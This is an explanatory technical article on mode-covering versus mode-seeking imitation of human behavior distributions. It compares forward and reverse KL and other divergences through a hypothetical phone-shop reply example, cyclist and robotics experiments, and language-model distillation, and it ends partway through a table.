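# Mode covering versus mode seeking in imitating human behavior distributions

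## What does it mean to imitate a distribution of human behavior?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of how people have acted. Engineers applied it to driving in the 1980s and have since used it for helicopters, robot arms and video games. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are also first trained to imitate written text.

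Imitating human behavior is simplest when everyone does the same thing in the same situation. Usually people differ, and the imitator's builder determines, intentionally or not, how much of that variation to keep. A mode-covering imitator reproduces the full range of human behavior, including the rare and bad parts, while a mode-seeking imitator concentrates on a portion of it.

### One question, four answers

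Suppose a phone shop has kept its staff's replies to customers who asked, "I dropped my phone in the sink. What should I do?" The replies fall into four kinds.

| Reply | For instance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A, adequate | "Switch it off and bring it in." | 50% |
| B, popular but false | "Bury it in rice overnight. The rice pulls the water out." | 30% |
| C, excellent | "Switch it off, don't charge it, and stand it in moving air for a day," with the reason for each step | 15% |
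| D, abusive | "You should try being less stupid." | 5% |

The shares are hypothetical, and later sections reuse them. The most common replies are deliberately not the best ones. The most common is only adequate, the second most common is a myth, and the reply a customer would most want appears about one time in seven.

Suppose someone asks for a program that imitates the staff. A program that always gives A behaves like the typical employee. A program that gives all four replies at the same rates as the staff is the most faithful copy, but it insults one customer in twenty. A program that always gives C imitates the staff at their best, although only 15% of their replies were C. All three programs give only replies that the staff gave, so the instruction "imitate people" doesn't specify which replies to give or how often.

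### Policies, modes and entropy

A demonstration is one recorded human response to a situation, in this case one saved reply. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response in each situation. The staff have a policy in this sense, even though nobody wrote it down. Their policy is $p$, with $p(A) = 0.5$, $p(B) = 0.3$ and so on, and the imitator's policy is $q$. The policy $p$ need not be good. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a theoretical study of imitation, allow the demonstrator's policy to be arbitrary.

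A mode is a distinct cluster of likely behavior. A recommendation of rice can be worded in hundreds of ways, which together make up one mode. "The mode", with the article, means the single most likely response, which in the shop is A. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, give the example of people teaching a robot to grasp an object. Some reach down and then across, others across and then down, and the choice is often subconscious. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025), another robotics paper, traces such clusters to two origins: a task may allow its goals to be met in any order, and different demonstrators may take different paths to the same goal. Which mode is imitated matters a good deal to the customer in the shop, though it hardly matters for the robot arm.

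Entropy measures how spread out a policy is. The formula is

$$H(p) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i},$$

and for the staff it gives 1.65 bits. Four equally common replies would give 2 bits, and a staff who always wrote the same thing would give 0. Entropy is blind to content. A shop whose staff gave C half the time and A only 15% of the time would have exactly the same entropy, which is worth remembering whenever someone reports that one model is "more diverse" than another.

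### What behavioral cloning copies

The standard way to build an imitator is behavioral cloning: choose the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. That probability is the policy's likelihood. For a file of 100 replies in the proportions above, it is

$$q(A)^{50} \, q(B)^{30} \, q(C)^{15} \, q(D)^{5}.$$

Numbers like this are tiny, so programmers take logarithms and minimize the average of $\log \frac{1}{q}$ over the demonstrations, called the log loss. A reply adds little to the loss if it is likely under $q$ and a lot if it is nearly impossible.

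It takes one line of calculus to see which $q$ wins. Moving a sliver of probability $\varepsilon$ onto reply A raises the log-likelihood by about $50\varepsilon/q(A)$, and the sliver has to come from another reply, at a cost worked out the same way. No such move helps once

$$\frac{50}{q(A)} = \frac{30}{q(B)} = \frac{15}{q(C)} = \frac{5}{q(D)},$$

and since the four probabilities must add up to 1, that happens only when $q$ equals the observed shares. Behavioral cloning, done perfectly, copies the staff's frequencies. Some alternatives show how it ranks other policies.

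| Imitator's policy (A / B / C / D) | Average log loss, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 15 / 5, the staff's own shares | 1.65 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25, all replies equally likely | 2.00 |
| 97 / 1 / 1 / 1, nearly always adequate | 3.34 |
| 1 / 1 / 97 / 1, nearly always excellent | 5.65 |

The policy that any customer would choose ranks last, well behind one that picks replies at random. The loss does not account for the quality of replies. A policy that *never* gives reply D does even worse, because a single abusive reply in the file makes its loss infinite.

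With finite data the copy is only approximate, but it improves predictably. Foster and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's policy is among a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy learned from $n$ demonstrations satisfies

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D_H^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The bound holds for demonstrators who act at random as well as for consistent ones. The condition about the candidates carries real weight, though. Human behavior is "stochastic and multimodal", in the words of Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, and they argue that the usual model designs in behavioral cloning are too limited to express it. If no candidate policy has room for all the modes, the proof offers no promise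 that the imitator will match them.

### Text as a sequence of actions

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This makes the model a policy, as Sun (2024) explains in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action adds that token to the text. For example, given "The color of the sky", the model picks "is", and then, given "The color of the sky is", it picks "blue".

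Training such a model on human text is behavioral cloning with a very large number of small decisions. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that the language modeling loss and the behavioral cloning loss have the same formula when the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the loss on a reply is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

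In the shop, suppose that every A and C reply opens with "Switch it off", every B reply with "Bury" and every D reply with "You". A well-trained model gives "Switch" a probability of 65% as the first word. After "Switch it off", it gives the A ending 77% and the C ending 23%, because the staff's replies split 50 to 15 at that point. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.77 gives the original 50% for A. The model reproduces the staff's shares without handling a whole reply as a unit.

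The shop's file has many replies to the same question, but most stretches of text occur only once in a training collection, so the model sees a single continuation and has to infer the spread from similar passages. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) tested how well this works, using a collection in which about 40 people had supplied the next word for each of 2,687 openings of English passages. They compared the human shares with those of language models by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. A distance of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. (A program that always answers A is 0.5 from the phone shop's staff.) GPT-2, a small model from 2019, averaged 0.64, and the far larger BLOOM averaged 0.61. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42, probably in large part because each half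 contains so few people.

A model trained only to predict text seems, if anything, to spread its probability more widely than people do, at least when the model is small. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. One was "He hated bees and feared encountering a ...", for which the most frequent human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". Their best model, with 2.8 billion parameters, ranked plausible words high, but it gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three in four people had chosen. Larger models in the series matched people better. All of them are tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact gap may not carry over to current models. Still, the result suggests that today's assistants probably become repetitive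 because of something that happens after this training.

### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, they train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of a base model's output. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then continued with governors, an executive order and notes on the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. A model that had been through the later stages, collectively called post-training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

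Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of prompts paired with answers worth copying, usually with the same loss. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both mainly use maximum likelihood, so both are behavioral cloning with different demonstrations.

In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, explains that this approach is appealing because qualities like tone, politeness or creativity are hard to pin down as one correct response for a model to copy.

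In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, receives a score for each, and shifts probability toward the ones that scored well. The score can come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences, in which case reinforcement learning is a form of preference training. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

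The order of the stages is a convention, and some developers depart from it. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of open models, reports that OLMo 2 had preference training before reinforcement learning, Apertus 1.5 had them in the reverse order, and a branch of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The important difference for the phone shop is that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning make a reply likely because it was common in the data, while preference training and reinforcement learning make it likely because it scored well. A judge who believes in rice will give B a good score.

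### Where an imitator becomes narrower than its data

An imitator can lose variety through the choice of data, the sampling rule or the training objective. All three are visible in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the models' training in unusual detail.

Data selection changes the distribution before training begins. The Olmo team sorted web pages by topic and estimated quality, and in one illustrative setting they discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the top 5% seven times. A model that perfectly fits the resulting data covers all of its modes, but those data no longer match the distribution of what people wrote. Some of the demonstrations aren't human either. Other language models wrote most of the answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3's reasoning version, so any narrowness in those models could pass to Olmo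 through ordinary cloning. The base model had already been trained on some synthetic instructions and answers.

An experiment in *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) shows how much the selection matters, using the same 40-person word collection. The experiment fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an assistant model that began at a distance of 0.81 from people. Training on the passages' original text, with one next word per opening, left the distance at 0.81. Training on only the most popular human answer reduced it to 0.56, and training on all the answers, in proportion, reduced it to 0.50. The distance between two groups of humans was 0.44. The most popular answers alone therefore produced most of the improvement, but including the minority answers brought the model closer to people. The model trained on all the answers also did worse on factual questions with a single correct reply.

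The sampling rule acts after training. A model supplies probabilities, and separate software draws a token from them, often after altering them. Ettinger and colleagues tested their assistants at a temperature of 0.6, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens, which together held roughly 5% of the probability. An operator can thus make the same trained model behave like the whole staff or like its most typical member by changing a setting.

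The remaining choice is the objective, the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. Suppose the shop's engineers replace the log loss with a count of how often the program's reply matches the one an employee gave. Foster and colleagues describe this version of cloning for demonstrators who always act the same way, where it is sensible, but the phone shop's staff vary in their replies. A program that copies their shares matches a randomly chosen employee 36.5% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.05^2$), while a program that always answers A matches 50% of the time. On the same data, then, the log loss selects the full spread of replies, while the count selects only A. A subtler version of this choice is between the two directions of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another. Minimizing the divergence averaged over human behavior leads back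 to behavioral cloning, while minimizing it averaged over the imitator's own behavior can favor a policy that leaves out most of the staff.

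## Why do the two directions of KL divergence fit the same behavior differently?

The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. Swapping the two sets changes the result, so there are two divergences to choose from. With $p$ for the human policy and $q$ for the imitator's, they are

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

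Both directions of KL divergence are zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The factor in front of the logarithm sets how much a difference between the policies on a given reply counts. In forward KL, this factor is how often people give the reply, and in reverse KL, it is how often the imitator gives it.

### Leaving things out and making things up

Suppose the phone shop's imitator never gives the abusive reply D and keeps the other three in proportion. Forward KL is then infinite, like the log loss, because it includes the term $0.05 \log (0.05/0)$. In reverse KL, the term for D is zero because it is weighted by the imitator's probability of giving D. The imitator gives each of the other replies 1/0.95 times as often as the staff do, so reverse KL is 0.07 bits.

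Now suppose that another imitator copies the staff 99% of the time and otherwise tells customers to put the phone in a microwave, which no employee ever suggested. Reverse KL is infinite because it divides by the human probability of the microwave reply, which is zero. Forward KL has no term for that reply. It is only about 0.01 bits, all of it because the imitator gives the genuine replies 1% less often than the staff do.

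| Imitator | Forward KL (bits) | Reverse KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never D, the rest in proportion | infinite | 0.07 |
| The staff's replies 99% of the time, the microwave 1% | 0.01 | infinite |
| Always A (adequate) | infinite | 1.00 |
| Always C (excellent) | infinite | 2.74 |

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern for robots, where forward KL has no explicit penalty for outlandish actions and reverse KL has none for failing to cover everything the demonstrator did. Reverse KL still penalizes omissions indirectly, because the model must move the missing probability to other replies. Dropping replies that make up a share $m$ of human behavior raises reverse KL to at least $\log \frac{1}{1-m}$, which is very little for D and one bit for A.

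Reverse KL, like the log loss, depends only on the frequencies of replies, not their quality. In the last two rows of the table, reverse KL is nearly three times as high for always giving the excellent reply as for always giving the adequate one, because fewer employees gave the excellent reply.

When the two policies nearly agree, the directions differ less than the infinities suggest. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if forward KL is at most $\delta$ nats, no single probability is off by more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A forward KL of 0.02 nats therefore keeps every reply within 10 percentage points of its human share. Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions, so a reverse KL of 0.02 nats gives the same 10 points, although the paper presents this as a guarantee that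 reverse KL cannot offer. The directions still differ on rare behavior, because an imitator can lose D altogether at a reverse KL of 0.05 nats, whereas losing D makes forward KL infinite.

### Behavioral cloning minimizes forward KL

Splitting the logarithm in forward KL gives

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} = \underbrace{\sum_i p_i \log \frac{1}{q_i}}_{\text{log loss}} - \underbrace{\sum_i p_i \log \frac{1}{p_i}}_{\text{entropy of } p}.$$

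The first sum is the log loss of behavioral cloning. The second is the entropy of the staff's replies, 1.65 bits, which the imitator can't change. So the policy with the lowest log loss also has the lowest forward KL. For example, the policy that picks uniformly at random among the four replies has a log loss of 2.00 bits, so its forward KL is 2.00 − 1.65 = 0.35 bits.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, use this identity to place cloning in a table of imitation methods, each written as minimizing a divergence. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, derives the same result for language models. Aboulalaâ also notes that the divergence, like the loss, splits into a sum over next tokens, with each context weighted by how often it occurs in the training text.

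Cloning compares the two policies only in situations that people were in, so an imitator that drifts into a situation no human faced receives no correction there. The competing methods in Ghasemipour and colleagues' table also compare which situations the imitator and the people reach. These methods therefore differ from cloning in two respects, so if they perform better in an experiment, that result alone does not show that the direction of the divergence is the reason.

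### One bell curve on two humps

Suppose cyclists are crossing a field with a tree in the middle. Half pass about 3 meters to its left and half about 3 meters to its right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters in each group. Their positions relative to the tree form two equal humps at −3 and +3. The imitator is a single bell curve with an adjustable center $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

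| Imitator | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Center 0, standard deviation 3.04 | 1.11 | 5.76 |
| Center +3, standard deviation 0.5 | 35.3 | 0.69 |

The wide curve in the first row is the best possible fit under forward KL. The log loss of a bell curve at position $x$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\log \sigma + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and forward KL averages this over the cyclists. The best $\mu$ is their average position, which is 0. The best $\sigma^2$ is their average squared distance from it, which is $3^2 + 0.5^2 = 9.25$, so $\sigma$ is 3.04. Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, give the general rule: a bell curve fitted by forward KL takes on the mean and variance of the data, whatever shape the data have. (Squared-error regression, which amounts to holding $\sigma$ fixed, averages between modes for the same reason.)

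A cyclist who followed this curve would often hit the tree. The curve peaks there, and about 26% of its positions lie within a meter of the trunk, compared with about 3 in 100,000 of the human ones. This adds little to forward KL, which averages over human positions, because almost none of those are near the tree. Shifting the curve onto the right-hand hump would remove the collisions, but the left-hand cyclists would then be 12 standard deviations from its center. Each of them would add about 72 nats to the loss, and they are half the data, which accounts for the 35.

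Reverse KL averages over the imitator's positions instead. A curve that matches the right-hand hump exactly has twice the human density there, since it puts all its probability where people put half of theirs. Its reverse KL is therefore $\log 2$, which is 0.69 nats or one bit, the same as for a shop assistant who always gives reply A, and for the same reason. The wide curve has a much higher reverse KL because it puts much of its probability in the gap, and at the tree its density is about ten million times the human density.

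The left-hand hump would be an equally good answer, and which one the imitator ends up on depends on where training starts. The starting point would still matter if the humps were unequal. If 90% of the cyclists pass on the left, a curve on the left has a divergence of 0.11 nats and a curve on the right has a divergence of 2.30. But near the right-hand hump, the smaller share only adds a constant to the divergence and doesn't change its slope. Training that starts there and follows the slope therefore stays there, even though the other hump is bigger. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) warns that an imitator reducing reverse KL by gradient descent may end up in a suboptimal mode.

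One way to make reverse KL less mode-seeking is to add noise to both the target and the model. *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024) does this when fitting a bell curve to two much narrower humps, also at −3 and +3. With little noise, the fit is strongly mode-seeking, as with plain reverse KL. More noise fills in the gap between the humps and encourages the curve to cover both.

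### Two things that "mode covering" can mean

Ke and colleagues use "mode-covering" for a policy that covers both modes plus the region between them. In their example, a race driver sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right, and the cloned policy drives into it. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a paper on training small language models from larger ones, illustrates mode covering with a student model whose single-peaked distribution spreads over the teacher's two peaks. Both are cases of mode averaging, which happens only when the model is too simple to represent the modes separately.

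If the cycling imitator has two bell curves instead of one, it can put a curve on each hump, which makes forward and reverse KL both zero. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) state the general point that if the imitator can match the demonstrator exactly, every divergence has the same best solution. Under forward KL, a flexible imitator covers the modes in the ordinary sense, giving each the same probability humans do, without steering into the tree.

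A flexible imitator needn't collapse under reverse KL either. Zhang, Bird and colleagues used reverse KL to train a neural network on seven clusters of points arranged in a circle, and it covered all seven. To help it, they blurred the data heavily at first and then gradually less, so that distant clusters could influence early training.

Reverse KL can lose modes even when the imitator has room for them. Consider a shop program that always answers A. Moving a little probability to C would steeply reduce its reverse KL, but a program trained on its own replies learns about C only by producing it, and this one never does. With forward KL, C would appear in 15% of the training examples, whatever the program currently answers. So for flexible models, the direction of KL affects which answers training finds as well as the distribution it would eventually settle on.

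Language models are in little danger of averaging between A and B, because a distribution over next tokens can have many peaks. Nothing forces the model to recommend switching the phone off in rice. Language models still don't match human text exactly. Aboulalaâ attributes this to the tail, since a language model of the usual design gives every one of its roughly 50,000 tokens some probability, however absurd the token would be. If the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. They directly add only about 0.04 bits per token to forward KL, for the same reason that the microwave added little.

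It is less clear how much of the difference flexibility removes in practice. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) trains robot policies with diffusion and flow models, which are both very expressive. It suggests that such models may soften the two tendencies, but predicts that the objectives will still perform differently.

### Other divergences, and Jensen–Shannon in between

Forward and reverse KL belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, define a member of the family by

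$$D_f = \sum_i q_i \, f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function (one that curves upward or is straight) with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives forward KL, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives reverse KL.

The behavior of $f$ at its two ends determines how a divergence treats actions that only the imitator or only people take. When only the imitator takes an action, the ratio $u$ is 0, and each unit of the imitator's probability directly adds $f(0)$ to the divergence. When only people take it, $u$ goes to infinity, and each unit of human probability adds the limit of $f(u)/u$.

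| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Cost of inventing | Cost of omitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u \log u$ | 0 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | infinite | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\frac{1}{2}\left[u \log u - (u+1)\log \frac{u+1}{2}\right]$ | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\lvert u-1 \rvert$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two, $m = (p+q)/2$:

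$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

The average $m$ of the two policies gives every action at least half the probability that either policy gives it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with $m$, therefore can't exceed $\log 2$, and neither kind of mistake gets an infinite penalty. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a widely used alternative to cloning, uses this divergence.

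Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves under several divergences. The best center was 1.01 for forward KL, 1.58 for reverse KL and 1.31 for Jensen–Shannon, and the width of the Jensen–Shannon fit also fell between the other two. Jensen–Shannon doesn't always produce an intermediate fit. In the cycling example, it is about 0.30 nats for the wide curve and 0.22 for the curve on one hump, so the one-hump curve fits better, as it does under reverse KL. Ke and colleagues observe that Jensen–Shannon can lead to either mode covering or mode seeking, depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point.

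The divergence can also be learned instead of chosen from the named members of the family. *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to learn the function $f$ during training, alongside the policy.

### Why reverse KL is harder to estimate

Minimizing forward KL requires only the saved human replies. It is equivalent to minimizing the log loss on those replies, which can be computed without knowing how likely any of them was under the human policy.

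Computing reverse KL requires replies from the imitator and the probability that a human would have given each one. The file doesn't contain those probabilities directly. If the imitator writes a sensible sentence that no employee happened to write, that sentence's share of the file is zero and the divergence is infinite. Zhang, Bird and colleagues describe this problem for raw data in general, and add noise to the data to avoid it.

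Many imitation methods train a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish human replies from the imitator's. Arenz and Neumann explain why this works. The best possible classifier, trained on equal numbers of each, assigns a reply a probability of $p/(p+q)$ of being human. The log odds are therefore $\log(p/q)$, and averaging them over the imitator's replies and flipping the sign gives the reverse KL. For the program that answers A 97% of the time and gives each other reply 1% of the time, an A has a 34% probability (0.5/1.47) of being human and log odds of −0.66, while a C has a 94% probability and log odds of +2.71. The program's reverse KL is 0.57 nats. If reinforcement learning uses the log odds as a reward, the program learns to give C more often, until C is as common as it is among the staff.

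In practice, a trained discriminator only approximates the optimal one. Arenz and Neumann note that the ratio is hard to estimate when behavior has many dimensions, especially in regions that neither the human nor the imitator visits. The reward also goes out of date as the policy changes, so a large update can rely on an estimate that no longer applies. Ke and colleagues add that the function the discriminator has to learn for reverse KL is unbounded, and learning it may take exponentially many samples. No finite file can show which behaviors have zero probability. A reply that the staff give once in a thousand times has a 90% chance of being absent from a file of 100, where it looks the same as a reply they would never give. Forward KL is almost the same in both cases, but reverse KL becomes infinite if the imitator ever gives a reply that the staff never would.

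The other common source is a teacher model. A large language model standing in for the human can compute a probability for anything the imitator writes, which makes the estimate straightforward. But the imitator then learns to match the teacher rather than the human. A teacher trained by forward KL on human text gives too much probability to text people would rarely write, and reverse KL counts whatever the teacher rates as likely as human. Ke and colleagues consider a third possibility, asking a person how likely they would be to take each action in the situations the imitator reaches. That may be feasible for a robot in a laboratory, but it seems impractical for millions of replies.

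This assumes that the target is human behavior, available as examples. When the target is a formula instead, forward KL becomes the harder direction to minimize, because it requires samples from the target. In reinforcement learning, for example, a reward function can score any answer, but nobody has a collection of answers drawn in the right proportions. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), on training models to reason, points out that forward KL is intractable in that setting and approximates it by comparing answers within a group. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) addresses the same problem for distributions from physics by reweighting the available samples to approximate samples from the target. Reverse KL is easier to use in these settings, and reinforcement learning for language models commonly minimizes it. However, GX-Chen, Prakash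 and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the resulting models are narrow more because of the target that the reward defines than because of the direction of the divergence.

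## When does the choice of direction change what is learned?

An imitator that can copy people perfectly, and trains long enough to do so, learns the same behavior under forward and reverse KL. The direction matters when the imitator is too simple to copy people perfectly or stops training too early. The clearest examples of imitators that are too simple come from robotics.

### Three policies and an action nobody took

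Ke and colleagues make the strongest case for reverse KL. They argue that learning one demonstrated mode, such as always passing an obstacle on the left, is enough in many control tasks.

Their smallest test is a choice among three actions. The demonstrator takes actions a and b equally often and never takes c. The imitator must choose one of three fixed policies. Policy A always takes a, and policy B always takes b. Policy M takes a and b with probability $\epsilon$ each, and c the rest of the time. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, M takes c 80% of the time.

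| Policy | Shares of a / b / c | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Jensen–Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| M | 10 / 10 / 80 | 1.61 | infinite | 0.42 |

Forward KL selects M. Each demonstrated action is five times rarer under M than under the demonstrator, so the divergence is $\log 5$. Reverse KL selects A (or B, which scores the same). As in the phone shop, forward KL is infinite when the model omits an action the demonstrator takes, while reverse KL is infinite when the model adds one the demonstrator never takes.

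This result depends heavily on the set-up. The imitator can't split its choices evenly between a and b, which would minimize every divergence. Forward KL also selects M over A only because A never takes b. If A took b by accident 2% of the time, its forward KL would be 1.27 nats, and forward KL would select A instead.

Minimizing Jensen–Shannon divergence selects the same policy as minimizing reverse KL at this noise level, but not at the default level Ke and colleagues used. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.28, where M takes c 44% of the time and has the lower Jensen–Shannon divergence. The selected policy changes at $\epsilon = 0.25$, where exactly half of M's actions are undemonstrated.

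The paper reports the same pattern on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the center, where the demonstrator reached the goal by more than one route. It lists every policy available to the imitator and computes each divergence exactly. The best policy under reverse KL went right, along one of the demonstrated routes. The best policy under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon went up, between the routes, which the paper counts as unsafe. Policies trained by gradient steps mostly differed in the same way.

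The paper's larger tests used six simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". Reverse KL did about as well as GAIL, the Jensen–Shannon method, on three of them and better on the other three. Both methods tended to get stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed in the task's true reward with a weight of 20%. Each demonstrator was a program with a single way of moving, so these tests don't show how either method handles several modes. The evidence that reverse KL handles them more safely therefore comes from the two toy problems.

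### Matching actions or matching situations

Behavioral cloning uses a different divergence from competing methods, and unlike them, it ignores which situations the imitator reaches. Ghasemipour and colleagues set out to separate the effects of these two differences. They showed that an existing method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), minimizes reverse KL over situations and actions, and then built a counterpart, FAIRL, that minimizes forward KL.

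| Method | Divergence | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | forward KL | actions, in human situations |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | situations and actions |
| AIRL | reverse KL | situations and actions |
| FAIRL | forward KL | situations and actions |

By the chain rule, FAIRL's divergence is the cloning divergence plus the forward KL between the situations people visit and those the imitator visits. Comparing FAIRL with cloning therefore tests the value of matching situations, while comparing it with AIRL tests the effect of the KL direction.

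The experiment used four simulated bodies and gave each method only four recorded runs, keeping one step in twenty. The scores below are returns (the total reward a policy collects in a run), averaged over three training seeds. Each policy took its most likely action at every step.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
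| AIRL (reverse KL) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

Both adversarial methods beat cloning by far more than they differ from each other. With eight times as many demonstrations, cloning still scored only 872 on HalfCheetah and 147 on Ant. DAgger, in which the demonstrator shows what to do in the situations the imitator reaches, did about as well as AIRL and FAIRL with 32 demonstrations, although it uses forward KL on actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that matching the visited situations explains most of the gain.

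They had also proposed that mode seeking helps, since an imitator with little data might do better to master one good behavior than to cover them all. They write that their results neither support nor refute this. The demonstrators were again trained programs, and a proper test would need demonstrators who behave in several ways. When the policies drew their actions at random instead of taking the most likely one, FAIRL beat AIRL on all four bodies, which is the opposite of what the mode-seeking idea predicts. But according to the paper, either method can outperform the other with enough tuning.

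FAIRL is also an imperfect substitute for minimizing forward KL. Let $r$ be the human frequency of a situation and action divided by the imitator's. AIRL's reward is $\log r$, which is the discriminator's log odds. FAIRL's reward is $-r \log r$, whose average over the imitator's behavior is exactly minus the forward KL. But each policy update treats the reward as fixed, so it can favor actions the imitator already overuses. If people split evenly between two actions and the imitator splits 25 to 75, FAIRL gives the underused action −1.39 and the overused one +0.27, while AIRL gives them +0.69 and −0.41. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the odd shape of FAIRL's reward as making the policy cover human behavior from the outside in. FAIRL's high scores are therefore better evidence for matching situations than for forward KL itself.

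### One destination for flexible models

In language models, most of the evidence on direction comes from distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher takes the place of the human in both divergences. *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) replaced the usual forward KL with reverse KL, on the grounds that it is better suited to models that generate text, and several later methods did the same.

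Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, objected that the argument for this switch rests on fitting one bell curve to several humps. A language model instead gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, in any shape. The slope of each divergence with respect to the logit of token $j$ is

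$$\text{forward: } q_j - p_j, \qquad \text{reverse: } q_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right).$$

Training settles when every slope is zero. For forward KL, that requires $q_j = p_j$ for every token. For reverse KL, the bracketed term must be zero for every token, because softmax never produces an exact zero. The ratio $q_j/p_j$ is then the same for every token, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the ratio is 1. A student that can set its logits freely therefore has no second-best mode to settle in. In toy examples, students trained with either direction of KL matched the teacher after 200 passes through the data, whatever the shape of the teacher's distribution.

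Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the two directions also push the student almost equally hard once it is close to the teacher. Here, "close" means that every token's probability is near the teacher's in relative terms, which a small average divergence doesn't guarantee. For example, the phone shop's staff give the abusive reply D 5% of the time, and two imitators give it less often and make up the difference with A.

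| Imitator (A / B / C / D) | Upward push on D, forward KL | Upward push on D, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 51 / 30 / 15 / 4 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 54.9 / 30 / 15 / 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.004 |

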